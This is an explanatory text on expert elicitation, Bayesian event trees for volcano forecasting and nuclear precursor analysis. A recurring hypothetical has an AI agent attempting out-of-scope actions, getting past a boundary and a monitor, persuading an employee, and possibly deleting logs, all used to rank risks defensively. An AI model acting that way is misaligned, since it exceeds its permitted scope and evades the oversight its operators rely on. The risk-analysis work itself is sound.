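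Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gave the example of a coin. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails, both have predicted equally well, so weights proportional to performance give a combined forecast of 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of the missing tail falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Leaving out a head lowers the probability of that head by the same amount. Over all ten tosses, this makes the performance-weighted forecast look about 100 times worse than it is.

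This reply is persuasive. Tests that hold back 20 per cent of the questions should have some of the same bias, so that bias cannot explain why performance weights did better in those tests. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

Other opponents argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to one such critique, objects that the critics did not use the extensive public data on expert performance. Cooke and colleagues tested the claim by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If differences in performance were only noise, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three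 expected by chance. They estimate that noise could still explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

These results support the general method more than the weights in any one panel. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received no weight in some recalculations and all of it in others. Cooke, who devised the model, also co-wrote both of the large favourable studies. A company with one panel and ten questions should therefore calculate the branch probability with both equal and performance weights, and look for more evidence if the choice changes the ranking.

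### Adding discussion with the IDEA protocol

If engineer C has a test system in mind and engineer A has live payments in mind, weighting their estimates won't fix the misunderstanding, and they need to talk. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) has experts discuss the question between two rounds of private estimates. The experts first research the question and answer it alone. A facilitator then shows them one another's answers, and they discuss their evidence and what the words in the question mean. Each expert then gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the analyst averages these with equal or performance weights. The experts do not have to agree, which reduces the pressure to follow a senior colleague.

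The protocol can also handle a single event, such as whether the company's next missed breach will do severe damage. Experts give a lower bound, then an upper bound, then a best estimate, so that the best estimate does not anchor the bounds. For a single event, the bounds are not percentiles of a measurable frequency, so they serve mainly to make the expert think. The classical model is less suited to such yes-or-no questions. According to Hanea and Nane, the version that handles them needs many more calibration questions and has rarely been used.

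In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a given date. After discussion, most participants had better Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between forecast and outcome, and gave narrower intervals. But the study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so reconsidering the questions might alone explain the improvement. Participants who commented and shared more material had better scores, but this may be because keen forecasters both contribute more and forecast better.

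Hanea and colleagues also found no reliable relationship in the tournament between the width of participants' intervals and their accuracy, which is a reason to be wary of confident experts. If the company let its engineers weight themselves by how sure they felt, C would have the most influence.

A full panel takes time that experts may not have. Comparing events with a cornerstone event, as De Persis and colleagues did, is quicker because experts answer in words such as "moderately" or "strongly" more probable. But the team set each phrase's numerical value using an event with an average probability of 0.5. An expert who calls an event "strongly less probable" than a 1-in-100 event could mean 1 in 300 or 1 in 10,000.

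### The volcano panels

Volcanologists have used elicitation when a wrong estimate could lead to deaths. After an eruption began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995, Willy Aspinall and colleagues used the classical model to combine scientists' judgements about what the volcano might do next. Cooke and colleagues say the model was a key support for decisions there until 2018. Colson and Cooke left Montserrat out of their comparison because many of its panels shared the same experts and so were not independent. Their reason is statistically sound, but the comparison therefore lacks the case most like a company that questions the same few engineers every year.

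At Vesuvius, Neri and colleagues (2008) had a panel of experts estimate the probabilities for a whole event tree. *Event trees for eruption forecasting at Vesuvius volcano* (Doronzo, Sandri and colleagues) describes how the tree runs from warning signs through the start and progress of an eruption to its style, size and resulting hazards. The experts first answered ten calibration questions about Vesuvius, and the analysts weighted the experts using a variant of the classical model. Each branch then received a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile instead of a single probability, so the uncertainty could be carried through the tree.

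To inform its experts' judgment, the Vesuvius project updated the historical record, reinterpreted old field data, collected new data and ran computer simulations of eruptions. Engineers judging the last branch for an AI agent would have no comparable record of past disasters, but they could examine what the agent can reach and simulate breaches before giving their estimates.

### How the layout changes the answers

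An expert's estimate for a branch also depends on which other branches the analyst has drawn. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated each branch's share of starting failures. Other groups saw the diagram without three of the named branches. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have been higher, to include the missing causes.

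| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | – |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 0.227 | 0.611 |

Participants moved only about a sixth of the missing probability to "all other problems" in the first shortened tree, and a little over a quarter in the second. They assigned the rest to the branches still shown. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience made the same kind of error. They gave the unnamed causes a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.44 when the tree listed those causes separately.

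Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has support s(A), the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Splitting A into parts A₁ and A₂ reminds people of evidence they had overlooked, so s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). In one of their studies, students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58 per cent of deaths in the United States. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave estimates totalling 73 per cent.

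Participants may also have trusted whoever drew the car diagram to include the main causes. Under either explanation, a company that divides one kind of failure into ten branches and another into two will tend to overrate the first in its ranking. An engineer who sees only the two routes in the example's fault tree may underestimate a third, such as the agent persuading an employee to act for it. The analyst can ask experts to list causes before they see the tree, or give half the panel a different layout and compare the totals.

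### Long chains of estimates

Using many steps can also distort an estimate, because errors at each step multiply. If an expert believes each of eight steps has a probability of 0.9 but says 0.7 to sound cautious, the final figure is 0.06 instead of 0.43, about seven times too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". One of his examples is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver noted that a 50 per cent chance at each would give Trump, who went on to win the nomination, about a 2 per cent chance overall.

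One surprising success does not prove that the estimate was wrong, but Yudkowsky is right that people forget to update after each step. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he first appeared. The same reasoning applies to a company's safeguards. Suppose a disaster requires eight steps, and the safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong. Each step has a probability of 0.95 if they are weak and 0.45 if they are strong. Each step considered alone has a probability of 0.7, and multiplying the eight together gives 0.06. The correct answer is 0.33, because a company that has failed at the first few steps almost certainly has weak safeguards. This problem can affect any long chain, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

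Hedging can make the result too high as well as too low, because it pulls estimates towards the middle and so raises the probability of an unlikely step. If a cautious expert doubled all four branch probabilities on the AI agent's path to severe damage, the estimated frequency would rise from once in 500 years to once in 31 years.

A detailed story can also make a chain of events seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group for the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The first group's average was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, although the second event cannot be more likely than the first. The invasion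 supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

Asking for a separate probability at each step helps keep a persuasive story from inflating the estimate for the whole path, because the product can't exceed the probability of the least likely step. Stating everything that has already happened helps estimators take it into account, and calibration questions can expose a habit of hedging in both engineers and language models. The analyst can also check the product of a few neighbouring steps against the record. In the example, the boundary and monitor estimates imply that 2 per cent of out-of-scope attempts get past both, which matches the ten-year record, where two of 100 attempts did. This check is more useful than asking engineers whether the whole path has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which few people could judge.

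## Updating the tree from monitoring data as a crisis unfolds

Past records and expert panels give each branch a starting value, but events can make that value outdated within hours. If the company in the AI agent example discovers a missed breach and sees large files leaving its network, the average chance of severe damage no longer applies to this breach. Volcanologists have the most developed methods for this kind of updating. A volcano may not have erupted for centuries, but instruments monitor it continuously, and officials need to know whether to evacuate.

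### The volcano tree and Bayes' theorem

Volcanologists first used event trees to forecast hazards at Mount St. Helens in 1980. *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (Newhall and Hoblitt, 2002) sets out a general tree for any volcano. The tree starts with the chance of unrest, meaning that earthquakes, ground movement, gas emissions or other signs rise above their usual levels. The next branches cover whether magma is causing the unrest, whether the magma will erupt, and how explosive the eruption will be. Later branches cover particular hazards, such as mudflows, and how far and in which direction they travel. The last two cover whether a particular person is in the way and whether the hazard kills them.

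The starting values differ greatly between volcanoes. More than half of the magma intrusions at Kilauea in Hawaii lead to an eruption, but at large volcanic centres with sticky, silica-rich magma, only one or two in ten episodes of unrest do. Newhall and Hoblitt use Bayes' theorem to revise such values when new signs appear. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | eruption) / P(sign | no eruption)

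The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation before an eruption divided by its probability during harmless unrest. If a certain kind of earthquake precedes 60 per cent of eruptions and also occurs in 20 per cent of harmless unrest, the ratio is 3. When the earthquakes occur, a prior eruption probability of 1 per cent rises to 2.9 per cent, because the odds go from 1/99 to 3/99. When they do not occur, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

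Such a sign can change a ranking only between outcomes that were already close. For two outcomes A and B that cannot both happen:

P(A | sign) / P(B | sign) = P(A) / P(B) × P(sign | A) / P(sign | B)

If a sign is three times as common before outcome A as before outcome B, seeing it makes A the more probable outcome only if B was less than three times as probable as A before the sign appeared. If B was ten times as probable, it remains the more probable outcome.

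The same figures can be used for the last branch of the AI agent's tree, where a missed breach does severe damage with probability 0.01. If large outgoing transfers accompany 60 per cent of severe breaches and 20 per cent of limited ones, seeing such a transfer raises the probability of severe damage to 0.029. The company would need more than four independent signs of that strength before severe damage became more likely than not. If it has never had a severe breach, it would also have to get the 60 per cent figure from a source other than its own records.

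Newhall and Hoblitt warn that volcanic unrest that doesn't lead to an eruption often goes unreported or stays in unpublished files. If 10 of 100 recorded episodes ended in an eruption but another 100 quiet episodes went unrecorded, the starting probability of an eruption should be 5 per cent instead of 10. That twofold error is as large as the effect of many weak signs.

### The five nodes of BET_EF

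Warner Marzocchi, Laura Sandri and Jacopo Selva turned the early part of this tree into software in 2008. They called it BET_EF, for Bayesian Event Tree for Eruption Forecasting. Its five branch points, or nodes, cover a fixed period ahead, such as a week or a month:

1. whether there is unrest
2. whether magma is causing it, given unrest
3. whether the magma erupts, given that it is causing the unrest
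4. where the vent opens, given an eruption
5. how large the eruption is or what form it takes, given an eruption at that place

BET_EF updates each node's prior with the volcano's past record. The user states how many observations the prior is worth, called the equivalent number of data. BET_EF counts the uniform distribution, beta(1, 1), as one observation, so the two parameters of a beta prior sum to one more than the stated number. For the eruption node in Auckland, New Zealand, *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* (Wild, Bebbington and Lindsay, 2022) uses a mean of 0.5 worth five observations, which is beta(3, 3). One magmatic episode that ended in an eruption would raise the mean to 0.57, or to 0.67 if the prior were worth only one observation.

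While a volcano is quiet, BET_EF relies on priors and the past record. Auckland has had 53 eruptions from separate volcanic centres in 193,000 years, and Wild and colleagues assume that one in five episodes of unrest there leads to an eruption. These figures give a prior probability of unrest of about 1 in 19,000 for any two-week period. One clearly anomalous signal at the first node raises the probability of unrest to 1, and the software then uses the monitoring data to estimate the probabilities at the magma and eruption nodes.

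The tree's switch to unrest mode can change the forecast more than any later signal. *Application of BET_EF to Mount Etna* (Brancato, Gresta and colleagues, 2011) gives Etna an average eruption probability of about 1 per cent a week when there is no unrest. With unrest but no anomaly at the eruption node, the probability is about 28 per cent, because magma causes about 95 per cent of unrest at Etna and magmatic unrest has about a 30 per cent chance of leading to an eruption. Steady ground tilt was enough to keep the tree in unrest mode for more than four years.

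At the location node, BET_EF by default gives equal weight to a prior map and to monitoring data, mainly earthquake locations. Wild and colleagues found that this weighting does not work in Auckland, where the next vent could open almost anywhere under a city of 1.6 million people. They tested a rule for evacuating any 500-metre square where the chance of a vent opening within 5 km exceeds about 1.4 per cent. One of their prior maps spreads the probability evenly over 3,312 squares, of which about 314 lie within 5 km of a square in the middle of the field. If an eruption is certain, the prior map alone contributes 4.7 percentage points to the chance of a vent opening within 5 km of that central square, even if all the earthquakes are on the other side of the city. The resulting evacuation zones extended well beyond the areas with warning signs.

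At Etna, the probabilities at the size node hardly changed during the crises because Brancato and colleagues had no signals that could indicate the size of a coming eruption. This is a serious gap when ranking severe outcomes, because the data improved the estimate of whether Etna would erupt but not of how bad the eruption would be.

### From a measurement to a probability

Experts usually give each signal two thresholds. A reading below the lower one is normal, and a reading above the upper one is fully anomalous. Between them, the degree of anomaly z rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a reading x:

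z = ½ × [1 − cos(π × (x − lower) / (upper − lower))]

For a signal that becomes worrying when it falls, such as gas emissions before some eruptions, the curve is reversed. For a yes-or-no sign, z is 0 or 1. Experts also decide how long an anomaly should count after instruments detect it, a period called its inertia.

At the magma and eruption nodes, the software multiplies each degree of anomaly by a weight and adds the results to get the total anomaly Z. The mean probability at the node is then:

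P = 1 − a × exp(−bZ)

With no anomalies, P is 1 − a. The parameter b determines how quickly P rises as anomalies accumulate.

The worked example below uses thresholds from Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater west of Naples, but its readings are invented. *From the detection of monitoring anomalies to the probabilistic forecast* (Marzocchi, Sandri and colleagues, 2024) lists the signals that experts chose for deciding whether magma is causing the unrest there.

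| Signal | Thresholds | Reading | Degree of anomaly | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift over three months | 5 to 15 cm | 12 cm | 0.794 | 1 | 0.794 |
| Deep earthquakes per day | 2 to 20 | 6.5 | 0.146 | 0.9 | 0.132 |
| New fractures in the ground | Yes or no | Yes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.200 |

The total anomaly is 1.126. If a is 0.9 and b is 1, the probability that magma is causing the unrest is 1 − 0.9 × exp(−1.126), or 0.71. With no anomalies, the probability would be 0.1.

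BET_EF treats 0.71 as the mean of a beta distribution, and the equivalent number of data determines its spread. The standard deviation is 0.13 if experts consider their choice of signals worth ten observations, and 0.26 if they consider it worth one. So the experts choose the forecast's apparent precision as well as the thresholds and weights.

### What a weight means

In the 2008 version, the weights set the relative importance of the signals, but the effect of any one signal also depends on b, which has a default prior that is uniform between 0 and 2. If a is 0.9, one fully anomalous signal with a weight of 1 gives a probability of 0.19 when b is 0.1 and 0.88 when b is 2. BET_EF accounts for this uncertainty with a distribution for b that it updates using past episodes of unrest, but many volcanoes have few episodes with good monitoring data. Wild and colleagues found that a later version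 of the software, PyBETUnrest, had replaced the distributions for a and b with single values, which it used at every node. They had to modify the program to restore the uncertainty.

Marzocchi and colleagues remove b and give every weight a fixed meaning of its own. They start from the entropy score, −ln(P), which measures how unpredictable an outcome with probability P is. The score is zero for a certain outcome and grows without limit as P approaches zero. They treat the score for the event not happening, −ln(1 − P), as a measure of how predictable the event is, and assume that it rises in a straight line with the total anomaly:

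−ln(1 − P) = k + Z, so P = 1 − exp(−(k + Z))

The parameter k allows for warning signs that the instruments cannot detect and for events that give no warning. It replaces a, since a = exp(−k), and should be larger for a poorly monitored volcano.

Experts can now set a signal's weight by deciding what probability it would imply on its own. If one fully anomalous signal should put the probability at 95 per cent, its weight is −ln(0.05) − k, or about 2.9 when a is 0.9. A signal with half that weight would give 79 per cent. The weights do not depend on how many other signals the observatory measures, so adding an instrument does not reduce the influence of existing signals.

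This makes the experts' assumptions much easier to inspect, but the formula does not follow from entropy alone. Marzocchi and colleagues chose the straight line because it was the simplest option. Their equation multiplies the chance of no event by exp(−weight × z) for each signal. Probabilities combine this way when each anomaly is a separate cause that could produce the event by itself, whereas Bayes' theorem treats anomalies as evidence.

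The difference matters most for rare events. One fully anomalous signal with a weight of 1 raises a probability of 1 per cent to 64 per cent, which would take a likelihood ratio of more than 170 under Bayes' theorem. A weight of about 0.02 would match the weak sign that raised 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent. But that weight would raise a probability of 50 per cent only to 51 per cent, while the same sign would raise it to 75 per cent under Bayes' theorem.

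Normal readings in the entropy model also cannot lower the probability below 1 − exp(−k), so the absence of an expected sign does not count as reassurance. The formula seems reasonable for deciding whether magma is causing unrest, where the event is plausible from the start. Likelihood ratios are safer for the last branch of the AI agent's tree, where severe damage has a probability of 0.01.

### Correlated signals and missing sensors

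Bayes' theorem allows analysts to multiply the likelihood ratios of different signs only if the signs are independent, both before eruptions and during harmless unrest. One sign with a ratio of 3 would raise a probability of 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent, and a second independent sign with the same ratio would raise it to 8.3 per cent. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at 2.9 per cent.

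Most pairs of signals fall between these cases. Suppose the second sign appears in 90 per cent of eruptions that show the first, and in 75 per cent of harmless episodes that show the first. Its likelihood ratio, given the first sign, is 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, and the two signs together raise the probability to 3.5 per cent. Treating them as independent would give a probability more than twice as high. In the agent example, alerts for large transfers and for unusual network traffic may both be detecting the same files.

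Volcanologists have mostly dealt with correlation between monitoring signals by judgement. At Etna, Brancato and colleagues began with 51 signals, later 56, and merged those that duplicated or closely followed others. In Auckland, Wild and colleagues gave half weight to each of two earthquake counts, one of larger earthquakes and one of smaller or unlocatable ones, because they expected the counts to rise together. Half weights are a reasonable approximation when both signals do rise together, but they understate the evidence from a signal that appears alone.

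Treating missing data as normal can lower a forecast without anyone noticing. Brancato and colleagues had no tremor data for the eruption node after 23 July 2001, so they entered tremor as normal for the rest of the period. In the worked example, losing the uplift reading and treating it as normal would cut the probability from 0.71 to 0.35. If the analyst thinks the missing reading is equally likely to be normal or fully anomalous, the correct probability is 0.56, the average of the results for those two readings.

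A network with few kinds of instrument always has the same problem. Auckland has permanent equipment for detecting earthquakes but none for gas or ground movement. In Wild and colleagues' tests, an imaginary eruption with only earthquake data received lower probabilities than one that also had gas and uplift data, because fewer signals could contribute to the total.

A working sensor may still miss the signal it is meant to detect. Groundwater can dissolve volcanic gases and hide them for months, as it did at Mount St. Helens before the 1980 eruption. When a sensor breaks, the missing reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' theorem because it provides no evidence either way. An analyst who counts it as normal wrongly lowers the odds of the event. But a missing reading is evidence when the event itself can disable the sensor. If an AI agent's severe breaches often involve deleted activity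 logs, a gap in the logs is a warning sign.

### Tests on past unrest

Brancato and colleagues ran BET_EF on data from Etna between January 2001 and April 2005, when three eruptions broke out on the volcano's flanks. The table shows their estimated probability that an eruption would follow within a week, given magmatic unrest.

| Eruption began | Day before | Day of onset | First day above 90 per cent |
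|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2001 | 93.1% | 92.6% | 12 July, five days before |
| 27 October 2002 | 80.9% | 95.2% | 27 October, the day of onset |
| 7 September 2004 | 29.7% | 28.1% | Not before the eruption |

Brancato and colleagues say in their summary that probabilities exceeded 90 per cent a few days before the 2001 and 2002 eruptions, but their daily figures support this only for 2001. Before the 2002 eruption, the probability stayed between 72 and 81 per cent for almost three weeks. The data showed no anomalies for the 2004 eruption, but tremor readings were missing, so any tremor anomalies would not have appeared.

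Long periods without an eruption are just as informative. From February to mid-August 2003, the estimate stayed between about 69 and 79 per cent while nothing significant happened, largely because past gas anomalies still counted towards it. From late August 2003 until the eruption in September 2004, the estimate was around 30 per cent or higher. Allowing for the chance that magma was not causing the unrest, this implies at least a one-in-four chance of an eruption each week, so eruptions should have begun in about 13 of those 53 weeks, but one began in only a single week. The forecasts were therefore far too high for most of that year, but still too low in the week of the eruption to serve as a warning.

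Even the good result for 2001 overstates the model's skill, because Brancato and colleagues had already run the model on that eruption. After the trial run, they revised most of the thresholds, especially at the eruption node, and set new ones for sulphur dioxide emissions after the 2001 eruption. They also dropped magnetic measurements because the data did not fully show the expected changes. These changes may all have been sensible, but an analyst who can set a threshold just below the reading that preceded an eruption will always appear to have predicted it.

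When there are many signals, an expert looking back can easily mistake a coincidence for a reliable precursor. The final Etna model had 39 signals. Suppose none of them had any predictive value, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being anomalous in the week before any given eruption. The chance that at least one of them would be anomalous before both of two eruptions is 1 − 0.96^39, or about 80 per cent.

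At Campi Flegrei, Marzocchi and colleagues applied the entropy model to the unrest of 1982 to 1984, when the ground rose by up to 1.79 metres and people felt about 5,500 earthquakes. They estimated only the probability that magma caused the unrest. This estimate peaked at 76 per cent in September 1983, after a fracture opened and deep earthquakes struck. Its 10th and 90th percentiles were 58 and 91 per cent when the experts' judgement was counted as ten observations.

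They offer this to illustrate the method, and it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy. The experts chose the signals and thresholds long after the episode, some of the instruments did not exist at the time, and missing earthquake magnitudes had to be assumed. There was no eruption, but magma may still have moved underground, so the forecast has no clear outcome to check against.

### Scoring forecasts before the final outcome

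The best available test from a real crisis comes from Sinabung, an Indonesian volcano that began a long series of eruptions in September 2013. *Construction of probabilistic event trees for eruption forecasting at Sinabung volcano* (Wright, Pallister and colleagues, 2019) describes six trees that US and Indonesian scientists made in 2013 and 2014. The scientists discussed the data and agreed on each probability, without automatic thresholds. *Using multiple data sets to populate probabilistic volcanic event trees* (Newhall and Pallister) describes this approach for crises that require a rapid assessment. Some trees still took three days to complete. For the first tree, the scientists used a sulphur dioxide reading of 814 tonnes a day from late October, unaware that the rate had since risen above 1,200.

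That first tree covered two weeks in November 2013, and five of its probabilities can be compared with what happened. The probabilities in the last three rows are conditional on an eruption of size 2 on the volcanic explosivity scale, which runs from 0 to 8.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruptions continue | 0.70 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Largest eruption is size 2 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.20 |
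| Ash falls | 1.00 | Yes | 0.00 |
| A lava dome forms | 0.25 | No | 0.06 |
| Hot avalanches of gas and rock travel up to 3 km | 0.05 | Yes | 0.90 |

The average squared error, or Brier score, is 0.25, the same as a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent to every question. Five related forecasts from one fortnight are too few to judge the method. Almost three-quarters of the total error comes from the avalanches, but these were among the most dangerous outcomes in the tree. Wright and colleagues report that, across all six trees, the most probable forecasts closely matched events, but some low-probability events also occurred, including the complete collapse of a lava dome in January 2014. A method can therefore predict the usual course of a crisis well but rank its rare and severe outcomes poorly.

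Intermediate nodes are still worth scoring because they provide evidence much sooner than the final outcome. In the agent example, the boundary fails in 10 of 100 attempts over ten years. Suppose one analyst had predicted a failure probability of 0.1 and another 0.05. This record is about eight times as likely under the first forecast. If the analysts agree about every other branch, they expect 0.02 and 0.01 cases of severe damage over the same period. A record with no severe damage is only 1 per cent more likely under the second forecast.

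Each node needs its own score, because a forecast can be accurate for the boundary but wrong about the chance that a missed breach does severe damage. The outcome must also be observable. Logs can show whether the boundary blocked an attempt, but the company may never learn about some of the breaches its monitor missed. If it counts only the missed breaches it discovers later, it will overestimate how well the monitor works.

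The entropy model allows a similar test. Marzocchi and colleagues propose grouping all periods with the same total anomaly and comparing the event's frequency in each group with the model's beta distribution. A clear mismatch would show an error that the model's stated uncertainty did not cover. The test requires many comparable periods, and an observatory that keeps changing its thresholds will have trouble collecting them.

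### The crises of 2025 and 2026

Event-tree probabilities are hard to find in public accounts of recent volcanic crises. When Kanlaon in the Philippines became more active in April 2026, the Daily Tribune's *Kanlaon remains under Alert Level 2; eruption possible* (2026) reported 54 earthquakes in a day, 1,162 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and an official's view that an eruption of magma was still possible. Nobody can score that forecast, because "possible" is compatible with either outcome.

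Other recent cases show why both kinds of error matter. In Infostart's *Harangi Szabolcs* (2026), the Hungarian volcanologist of that name describes how rising magma caused more than 3,000 earthquakes near the Greek island of Santorini in 2025. Many people left the island, but there was no eruption. In a volcano tree, this path follows the branches for unrest and magma but stops before eruption. In August 2025, Krasheninnikov in Russia's Kamchatka region erupted without warning after 475 years of quiet. A tree that relied on monitoring data would have given that eruption little more than its background probability.

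A more demanding test is under way at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off Oregon. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) describes the first real-time use of a physics-based model previously applied only to past data. The model is not an event tree, but the experiment avoids the main weakness of the Etna study by making forecasts before the eruption. Predicting the date has already proved difficult. According to Philenews' *Axial Seamount*, experts had thought an eruption possible by the end of 2025, and when none came, they moved the likely date to the middle or end of 2026. The experiment's plan also allows documented adjustments to the model before the eruption, so a fair score must use each forecast as first issued.

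## Near misses as partly completed accident sequences

Precursors are far more common than the disasters they could have become. In the AI agent example, severe damage happens once in 500 years, but about ten precursors occur each year. These are the agent's out-of-scope attempts, one of which gets past the boundary. A precursor's conditional severe-failure probability is the chance that it would have gone on to the severe end state. For reactors, that end state is core damage, so engineers call this probability the conditional core damage probability.

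### How the reactor programme began

The outside review that criticised the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1978 also recommended more use of operating experience, and that significant accident sequences and precursors "be subjected to the kind of analysis contained in WASH-1400". The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, considers the timing unfortunate. The accident made the work urgent, but it focused the programme on how close individual events had come to core damage, with less attention to ranking types of precursor by how often they occur.

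The programme could use existing reports. US law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from the terms of their licences. The reports have a standard format, the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, and the penalties for concealment are severe. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute.

Analysts read about 19,400 reports for 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) screened about 8,400 reports covering the next two years, reviewed 390 in detail and kept 58. They looked for failures of systems that should have worked, multiple failures in one event, and unusual initiating events. They acknowledge that the selection involved judgement and that other reviewers might have chosen a somewhat different set. The first screening also relied on abstracts,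 so reviewers could miss an important event if its abstract was poor.

The numbers are now much smaller. Plants issued 165 reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24 and identified nine precursors. They added a tenth from an inspection finding about a failed emergency generator, for which the plant had issued no report.

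### From an event to a probability

The first precursor analysts used standard event trees for four initiating events: loss of the main feedwater supply, loss of outside electricity, a small coolant leak and a break in a steam line. They drew separate trees for the two US reactor types and special ones for events that did not fit the standard trees.

To assess an event, the analyst finds its place on the tree and gives each barrier that failed a failure probability of 1. Every other barrier keeps its normal failure probability, even if it worked during the event. The analyst may lower the probability for a failed barrier to allow for repairs. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that the programme represents an observed failure by the chance that operators would not have recovered from it. If they could have restarted a pump in time in nine cases out of ten, the branch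 gets a probability of 0.1 instead of 1.

Analysts in the first study used the same ratings to estimate normal failure probabilities. *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983) says they added up the ratings for all failures of a safety function, then divided by the estimated number of times the function had been needed or tested. Three failures with ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in 2,000 demands would give 1.6/2,000, or 0.0008. Where the analysts could not estimate a probability from precursors, they used other sources, including WASH-1400.

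In the AI agent example, suppose the monitor catches a breach. The boundary has failed, so the analyst sets its failure probability to 1. The monitor worked, but the analyst still uses its normal 0.2 chance of missing a breach. The chance that a missed breach does severe damage is 0.01, so the conditional probability of severe failure is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002.

A weakness can also count as a precursor even if no event exposed it. Suppose the company discovers that its monitor was switched off for 30 days. It would expect 0.082 breaches in that time. With no monitor, the chance of severe damage would be about 0.082 × 0.01, or 0.00082, compared with 0.00016 if the monitor had been working. The precursor's score is the increase, 0.00066. For reactors, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls this the increase in core damage probability.

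Analysts need to assess overlapping weaknesses together. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the last successful test. If a second generator was out for maintenance for five days during that month, the plant may have been without both on those days, leaving it less protected than either outage would alone. Analysts therefore search up to a year of the plant's other reports for overlaps.

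### Ranking the precursors

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the conditional probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least 1 in a million. It calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and reports significant ones to Congress. The threshold for an initiating event can be higher at some plants, to exclude routine shutdowns. A transformer fire that shut down the Waterford reactor in March 2024 did not qualify because its conditional probability was 6 in a million and Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

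The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) lists the significant precursors. The highest-ranked event after 1981 was at Davis-Besse in June 1985, with a conditional core damage probability of 1 in 100. The reactor lost its main feedwater, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply to both steam generators, and a relief valve failed to close properly. At Salem Unit 1 in February 1983, both automatic shutdown breakers failed, and a manual shutdown followed about three seconds later. The same failure recurred within three days. The NRC put the conditional probability at 1 in 200, although almost no actual harm occurred.

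Ranking is less precise within the lower classes. For seven of the ten precursors in 2024, the programme used the results of a separate inspection process, which gives a colour-coded class rather than a number. All seven are "white", meaning between 1 and 10 in a million, so the published results do not rank them against one another.

The company with the AI agent would need a higher threshold than one in a million, because that would include all 200 tasks a year. Even a task on which the agent makes no attempt has a conditional probability of 0.00001, since the agent might have made one. If the company chose 1 in 10,000, it would rank a missed breach first (0.01), followed by a caught breach (0.002), the monitor outage (0.00066) and a blocked attempt (0.0002).

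This order is more reliable than the numbers. All four figures include the same uncertain last branch, so if that branch's probability is really 0.1 instead of 0.01, each figure rises tenfold and the order stays the same. The order loses this advantage when the company compares events on different paths, such as a leaked customer list and a stolen payment, because an error in one branch may affect only one of them.

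### The record since 1969

According to the 1983 minutes, the original analysts judged that 52 of the precursors from 1969 to 1979 had a probability of severe core damage above 1 in 1,000. The precursors from those years gave an estimated 2.3 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, about 14 times lower. Precursors were about as frequent as before, but the protection that remained when they occurred was better. Cottrell and colleagues attribute the improvement to more reliable systems, additional ways to protect the core, and fewer linked failures.

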